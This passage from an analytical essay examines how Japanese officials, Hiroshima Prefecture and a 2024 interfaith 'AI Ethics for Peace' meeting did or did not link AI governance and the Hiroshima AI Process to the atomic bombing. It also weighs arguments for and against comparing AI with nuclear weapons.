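Hidehiko Yuzaki, the governor of Hiroshima Prefecture, issued a declaration on AI on 10 September 2024, titled 「ＡＩで未来を切り開く」ひろしま宣言 ("Hiroshima Declaration: Opening Up the Future with AI"). His slides begin with a shrinking and ageing population, growing inequality and a feeling of stagnation, rather than the city's past, and present AI as a way to address these problems.

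Yuzaki made a commercial case for Hiroshima. He listed its concentration of industry, its spirit of taking on challenges, and a way of life with city and nature close together. He also said that Nvidia's H200 chip, used in data centres for generative AI, contains memory made in Hiroshima. The prefecture wants to produce ten "unicorn-class" companies, meaning start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, in ten years. The local examples of AI at work are finding damaged roads from dashboard cameras, improving oyster farming, counting the grapes in a bunch so that growers can thin them faster, and steering boats without a crew.

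The declaration came with three programmes. The first is the "AI Sandbox", where developers can test early-stage ideas, local firms can take part free of charge, and failure is acceptable. The second is a laboratory for exploring unusual uses of AI. The third is an AI club for 180 pupils from 20 high schools, with coaches from 30 companies and organisations. One of the pupils' ideas is to use data analysis to win the prefectural baseball championship.

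The slides do not mention the bombing, or even the Hiroshima AI Process. One heading, 広島の歩み ("Hiroshima's path"), might allude to the city's recovery after 1945, but the text beside it does not confirm this. In the declaration's title, Hiroshima is written in rounded hiragana (ひろしま), which Japanese local governments often use to seem friendly, rather than in the katakana associated with the bombed city. The prefecture was still promoting the programme in the same terms in February 2026, when it held an event to show residents the laboratory's work.

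Hiroshima Prefecture linked the G7 summit to its peace work but not to its AI work, although the summit had given the city's name to an AI initiative. The prefecture's *被爆・終戦80年における平和の取組* (2025) ("Peace initiatives in the 80th year since the bombing and the end of the war") opens with the dead of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and calls for the abolition of nuclear weapons as soon as possible. It describes the summit as a turning point towards that goal, along with the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize for Nihon Hidankyo, the national federation of survivors' groups.

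### Officials and experts who did discuss AI and nuclear weapons

Kishida's government discussed AI and nuclear weapons together outside the Process. Kishida had set up the International Group of Eminent Persons for a World without Nuclear Weapons, made up of experts from countries with and without such weapons. At its fourth meeting, in Yokohama on 21 and 22 May 2024, the group discussed how AI and other new technologies affect nuclear disarmament. According to Jiji Press, its chair, Takashi Shiraishi, said that AI brought risks and opportunities for disarmament and arms control, and called for dialogue between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

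In the same week, Kishida sent a message to the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to the British summit. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he promoted the Process there and again gave disinformation as his example of a risk. His government was therefore well aware that AI might matter for nuclear weapons, but it treated this as a disarmament question. The experts in Yokohama were also concerned with what AI could do to nuclear arms control, which is a different question from whether AI itself resembles the bomb.

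The Chugoku Shimbun's *International Group of Eminent Persons to make proposals next summer* (2024) observed that in four meetings the group had failed to tackle the elimination of nuclear weapons directly and had focused mainly on managing the risks of AI. The local newspaper has campaigned for abolition for decades, and in this case it treated AI as competing with that cause for attention, rather than as a new reason to listen to Hiroshima.

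Masaaki Taira came closer than anyone in office to linking the Process to the nuclear comparison. As minister for digital affairs under Ishiba, he sent a video message to the Friends Group in 2025. On 12 June 2026, by then an ordinary member of parliament, he gave a keynote at a technology fair near Tokyo. The only published account of the speech is a summary by the host, an American think tank, in the Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026).

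Taira named four risks that no country can manage alone: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that develop autonomously, and the loss of human control. He argued that if only the West tightened its rules while others went ahead freely, this would create imbalance rather than safety. He called for international governance modelled on how the world learned to manage nuclear weapons, and insisted that China must take part. He said Japan aimed to contribute through efforts such as the Hiroshima AI Process.

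Taira compared AI with nuclear weapons as a problem of governance between rival powers. The summary does not refer to the victims or to the city in 1945, so it does not establish a link between the Process and the bombing. The title suggests a connection between the bombing and AI, but the Boston Global Forum labels the text a "Keynote summary", so the host may have chosen the title. "Hiroshima" in the title could also mean only the 2023 summit.

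The comparison also shows how far the Process is from what Taira wanted. Countries manage nuclear weapons through binding treaties, and inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not used in bombs. The Process has no binding rules or inspectors, and China was not among the founding members of the Friends Group. At most, the Process could be a first step towards such a system.

### Possible reasons for the silence

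No official has publicly explained why the speeches on AI leave out the bombing. The omission may not need much explanation, since a minister opening a conference on company reporting has no obvious reason to mention the bombing. But Japanese leaders often refer to it in other settings, and the name of the Process gave them an easy opportunity to do so in each speech.

Japan's welcoming attitude to AI is a plausible reason, since a government that wants investment and exports is unlikely to choose to compare AI with an atomic bomb. The attitude is well documented. Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, told *Kizuna* that Japan "tends to take a positive stance" on AI and stands between those who promote it and those who lean towards regulation. Takaichi called AI a cornerstone of her growth strategy. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *AI Diplomacy* page describes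 support for the foreign expansion of Japan's AI business alongside the work on risks. The link between this attitude and how the government talks about AI is an inference, and Taira's keynote counts somewhat against it. He made the nuclear comparison in the same speech in which he praised Japan's AI-friendly policy, which he said had attracted six to seven trillion yen for data centres, though he no longer had to speak for the government.

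The kinds of risk officials had in mind probably mattered too. GZERO Media noted in May 2024 that Japan's framework focused on disinformation, and the speeches are consistent with this. A slide shown in July 2025 by Minoru Kiuchi, the Cabinet Office minister for science and technology policy, adds crime, leaks, cyberattacks, jobs, copyright and education to the risks, and lists national security among AI's benefits. His slides also state the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Next to harms like these, a reference to Hiroshima's dead would have seemed out of proportion, and perhaps disrespectful to the survivors. The focus on these risks is documented, but its effect on the speeches is again an inference.

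A third possibility is that officials wanted to avoid embarrassing partners with nuclear weapons, above all the United States, which dropped the bomb and is home to most of the leading AI companies. No direct evidence supports this, and it explains little. Kishida had brought the leaders of three nuclear powers to the museum and closed the summit with a long speech about the bombing, so diplomatic tact alone would not have kept him from briefly mentioning it in Paris.

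The most likely reason is that officials thought of AI and the bombing as separate policy areas, each with its own meetings and vocabulary. This too is an inference, but it best explains Kishida's two messages in one week of May 2024, Ishiba's use of "A-bombed nation" only when he discussed the nuclear treaty, and a prefecture that ran a peace programme and an AI programme side by side.

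## The 2024 religious meeting in Hiroshima and the comparison of AI with the bomb

Japanese officials kept AI and the atomic bombing separate, but religious leaders openly linked them at a meeting in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024, two months after Kishida's speech in Paris. The meeting, called "AI Ethics for Peace", had four organisers: the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, the interfaith group Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, and the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. According to the closing press release, Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), more than 150 people from 13 countries took part. They represented eleven religions, including Buddhism, Shinto, Hinduism, Sikhism, Christianity, Judaism and Islam.

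### The signing of the Rome Call

The main event was the signing of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary statement of six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Its supporters want developers to build ethics into AI from the design stage, an approach they call "algorethics". The Academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government first signed the Call in Rome in February 2020. Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and sixteen more religious leaders, mostly from faiths with roots in Asia, signed in Hiroshima.

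The Call does not mention weapons or war, so the link with 1945 came from the setting and from what people said there. The organisers explained their choice of city in Rome Call's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the press release for the first day, writing that no other place "bears witness to the consequences of destructive technology" as Hiroshima does. AsiaNews, the news agency of a Catholic missionary institute, went further in *Religions and Big Tech in Hiroshima for an ethics of artificial intelligence*, calling the bombing the result of "an inhuman form of development of technology".

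On the second morning, a survivor named Yoshida (吉田章枝) was due to speak for twenty minutes, according to Religions for Peace Japan's advance programme. The participants would then adopt a joint statement, the Hiroshima Appeal, walk to the cenotaph and lay flowers. Next they would sign the Appeal in the Peace Memorial Park, and the ceremony would end with a peace bell and a silent prayer. The organisers' press releases did not quote Yoshida's testimony.

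Participants were hopeful, stressing what AI could do for peace rather than any "apocalyptic threat", according to *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024), a Religion News Service report published by Christian Today. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, saw Hiroshima as an example of recovery as well as a warning. She told the agency that "the people of Hiroshima turned the narrative around" and that the signatories hoped to do the same for AI.

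### Japanese officials and the mayor's letter

The programme listed Kishida and Karen Makishima, a former digital minister, as speakers at the opening, and gave Taro Kono, the digital minister at the time, five minutes just before the signing. It is unclear which of them came or sent a message. In their closing press release, the organisers wrote only that "top representatives of the Japanese Government" were present at the signing.

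No text of the politicians' remarks has come to light, so they may have mentioned the Process or even connected it with the bombing. This is the most important gap in the record, because a minister speaking about AI beside the cenotaph would have had good reason to make that connection. The organisers' press releases are weak evidence that nobody did. On the first day they quoted speakers from Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and two UN bodies, but no Japanese politician. If a prime minister had tied his own AI initiative to the bombing, the organisers would probably have quoted him, because it would have suited their theme.

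In a letter of welcome dated 9 July, the mayor of Hiroshima, Matsui (2024), described visitors leaving flowers and paper cranes at the memorials to the bombing. In the next sentence he recalled that the G7 summit had brought world leaders and the media to the city. He concluded that holding the meeting in Hiroshima would increase its impact, for example through wider news coverage.

Kazumi Matsui mentioned the summit and the memorials together but did not connect either with AI. His letter uses the term only in the meeting's title, and it does not mention the Process. Much of the rest is about the city's rivers, boat cruises, open-air cafes and food. Near the end he invited the participants to share in the "Will of Hiroshima", which he described as overcoming hatred and yearning for all humanity to live together and prosper. He did not apply that idea to technology, although the participants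 had come to do so.

### The argument of the Hiroshima Appeal

The meeting produced two texts named after the city. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, presented one of them, a "Hiroshima Addendum" on generative AI that supplements the Rome Call. According to its Japanese text, users should be able to immediately recognise machine-made images, sound, video and text, and there should be reliable ways to trace where digital content comes from. The G7 asks for much the same in Action 7 of the code of conduct.

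The other text is about war. In Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal*, the religious leaders argued as follows:

1. In 1945, war and the military use of "a leading-edge technology" brought a massive tragedy to Hiroshima.
2. The experiences of survivors, and the city's research on peace, show how much harm such technology can do. The inscription on the cenotaph promises that "we shall not repeat the evil".
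3. The danger is growing again. The world has 56 armed conflicts, the most since the Second World War, and the divisions behind them raise the risk of nuclear war.
4. AI is today's leading-edge technology, and armed forces already use it. Weapons can attack without human judgement, and governments may one day leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI.
5. People must therefore develop and use AI responsibly. The leaders based this duty on the Golden Rule, which many religions share: do not do to others what you would not want done to yourself.

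The comparison depends on the fourth step. The Japanese text of the Appeal uses the same term, 最先端技術 ("most advanced technology"), for both the bomb and AI, but the leaders compared only what people do with new technology in wartime. They did not argue that AI is as destructive as the bomb or that it might escape human control. The leaders also assumed, without saying so, that the people who make a technology share responsibility for its use, but they did not discuss the scientists who built the bomb, who would have been the obvious test of this assumption.

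The leaders ended by demanding an immediate end to all armed conflicts, the abolition of nuclear weapons, and a worldwide commitment to use AI only for the good of humanity and not "to harm or destroy life". Read literally, the last demand would rule out any use of AI in a weapon that kills, even with a person in charge.

The leaders also wrote of the "Spirit of Hiroshima", which they defined as a longing for eternal peace and the elimination of nuclear weapons. The Japanese version of this phrase writes the city's name in katakana (ヒロシマの心), the script associated with the bombed city, although the rest of the text uses the ordinary characters. Two months earlier, Kishida had used the phrase "spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process" to mean something quite different.

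### Autonomous weapons

The Appeal takes a strong tone on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but its request is vague. The leaders called on the countries concerned and the United Nations to take "the steps necessary" as quickly as possible, without naming any. The English version says these weapons "enable attacks to occur" without human judgement, while the Japanese version says, more cautiously, that they could lead to such attacks.

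Pope Francis was more specific in *Message of the Holy Father Francis* (2024), where he told the participants that the world should reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use". He added, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He was quoting his address to the G7 leaders in Italy on 14 June, so the governments behind the Process had heard the same plea a month earlier. He also called the choice of Hiroshima "of great symbolic importance", and he mentioned the G7 but not its AI process.

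The Process's documents do not cover military uses of AI, the subject on which the meeting's comparison with 1945 rests, so they have no counterpart to this demand. The nearest passage, on nuclear risks in Action 1 of the code, is about people using AI to obtain a weapon, whereas the religious leaders feared that a nuclear-armed state could let a machine decide when to fire its weapons. The code does not directly prevent a company from supplying AI for an autonomous weapon, although its general warning against systems that pose substantial risks to safety might apply. The omission is not very surprising, because governments discuss such weapons mainly in separate UN talks.

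### Arguments for the comparison

One argument for comparing AI with the bomb is that both technologies developed faster than the rules for them. In *From the Nuclear Age to the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Asagiri (2026) writes that AI is changing military planning, intelligence and cyber operations in ways that the institutions founded after the Second World War "were never designed to govern". Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who had opened the Hiroshima meeting as head of the Pontifical Academy for Life, made a similar point at a peace gathering in Assisi, Italy, in October 2026.

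History partly supports this argument. Governments took 23 years after the bombing to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the G7 issued its code eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. But the code, unlike the treaty, is voluntary, so the delay between AI and effective rules may be longer than eleven months.

Survivors' testimony provides a different kind of support. Katsuko Tanaka, who was six when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, also spoke in Assisi. In his Inter Press Service account of the gathering, *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity’s Restraint* (2026), Katsuhiro Asagiri writes that such voices challenge the language of nuclear deterrence, which measures security by military capability rather than by the lives at stake. The same could be said of a debate on AI that is mostly about speed and market share. Testimony can show what it is like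 when people use a terrible weapon on a city, but the main dispute is over how likely AI is to cause anything similar, which testimony cannot show.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to the comparison is that the bomb was a weapon from the start, while AI is a general tool. *Religious Leaders, Academic Experts, and Tech Leaders Discuss AI Ethics for Peace* (Ichikawa, 2024) reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, raised this difference at the Hiroshima meeting. He said that people harnessed the atom as a weapon before they made it a tool, whereas AI began as a tool and needs regulation so that it does not become a weapon. Darío Gil, the head of research at IBM, told the meeting that AI is a "horizontal technology" that affects every sector. Cisco's *In Hiroshima, a call for peaceful, ethical AI* (2024) describes the aim of the event as ensuring that AI, "unlike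 atomic energy", serves only peace.

These companies sell AI, so they had good reason to prefer the word "tool". Their point is still correct for most uses of AI, since very few people use it to fight wars and a great many use it for ordinary work. But the Appeal states its signatories' belief that AI-guided drones were already attacking people on several battlefields. If they were right, the change that Smith wanted to prevent had begun before he spoke. The tool objection is stronger against a ban on all AI, which nobody at the meeting proposed, than against limits on its military use.

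A related objection is that AI would be harder than nuclear weapons to control by treaty. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and making them takes rare materials that inspectors can track. Companies build most advanced AI, and they can copy a finished model as easily as any other file. Taira has proposed rules modelled on nuclear treaties, but these would have to cover far more actors, and inspectors would have less to check. No speaker at the meeting is on record as making this objection, but the guest list reflected it, since the organisers invited technology companies as well as public officials. One reply is that states remain the buyers and users of military AI, so treaties between them could cover the uses that the Appeal condemns. Such treaties would do little about misuse by criminals or accidents at companies.

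The last objection is that the United States bombed Hiroshima deliberately and the bomb worked as its makers intended. The bombing is therefore a poor precedent for the fear that AI systems will malfunction or pursue goals of their own, which is a large part of the debate on AI safety. *Perché Hiroshima* ("Why Hiroshima") (Baroli, 2026) describes the records of the Target Committee, the American group that helped to select the cities to bomb. The committee weighed geography, military value and psychological effect, and Hiroshima was suitable partly because it was still intact.

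This objection does not refute the Appeal, which addresses deliberate use in war, but it does expose a weakness in the demand for human control. People made every important decision in 1945, from choosing the target to releasing the bomb, and their involvement did not save the city. Tiziana Catarci, an Italian AI researcher who spoke in Assisi, described a modern version of the problem, in which an operator may approve a machine's recommendation without understanding it or being able to challenge it. Keeping a person in charge may be necessary, but Hiroshima is evidence that it is not enough. The religious leaders' other demands, for moral restraint and the abolition of nuclear weapons, fit the history better.

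On balance, the comparison is reasonable for military uses of AI, such as weapons that kill without a human decision. It is weak for most of what the Process covers, because a false video or a breach of copyright has little in common with the destruction of a city.

### Commentary in 2026

By 2026 politicians and campaigners outside the Japanese government were making the comparison more often. Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, warned that AI without international regulation could become a threat on the scale of the Hiroshima bombing, according to CNN Indonesia's *Ancaman AI Tanpa Regulasi Disebut Setara Tragedi Bom Hiroshima* (2026). No serving minister from Japan, a fellow G7 member, is known to have made the same comparison.

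From 14 to 16 July, more than 200 people, including about 30 Nobel laureates and representatives of prize-winning organisations, were due to meet near Rome for an assembly on AI and nuclear war. It ended with the signing of a "Rome Declaration for a Disarmed and Disarming Peace" in the city hall, according to Global Issues' *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026). Akira Kawasaki, a Japanese disarmament campaigner, describes the declaration in *AIと核兵器* ("AI and nuclear weapons", 2026), a column for the newspaper of Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' federation. He writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took part alongside anti-nuclear groups. The declaration, as he describes it, warns that an AI race as dangerous as the nuclear arms race is about to begin. Its supporters want to stop both races, prevent irresponsible use of AI in nuclear weapons systems, and abolish those weapons. They also want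 governments, companies and international bodies to slow AI development and to test and verify the results.

Kawasaki hoped that the control of AI and nuclear weapons could become a shared subject that gets divided countries talking again. The Chugoku Shimbun was less welcoming, and had complained in 2024 that AI was distracting Kishida's expert group from nuclear abolition. Asagiri was more careful about the comparison, calling nuclear weapons and AI "two very different technologies" that share the potential for catastrophic harm. The organisers in Assisi had also given them separate forums, and Asagiri brought them together in one article.

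The Process is not part of these arguments. Kawasaki presented the declaration's demands to an audience of survivors without mentioning that Japan already had an AI initiative named after Hiroshima. Asagiri began both of his articles with the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and then turned to AI, but he did not mention the Process at that point either.

Even less has been written about the Process's name. No known article praises it as a tribute to the city or criticizes it as a misuse of the city's suffering. This is most likely because few people outside AI policy have heard of the Process, and those who work on it are used to G7 initiatives being named after their host cities.
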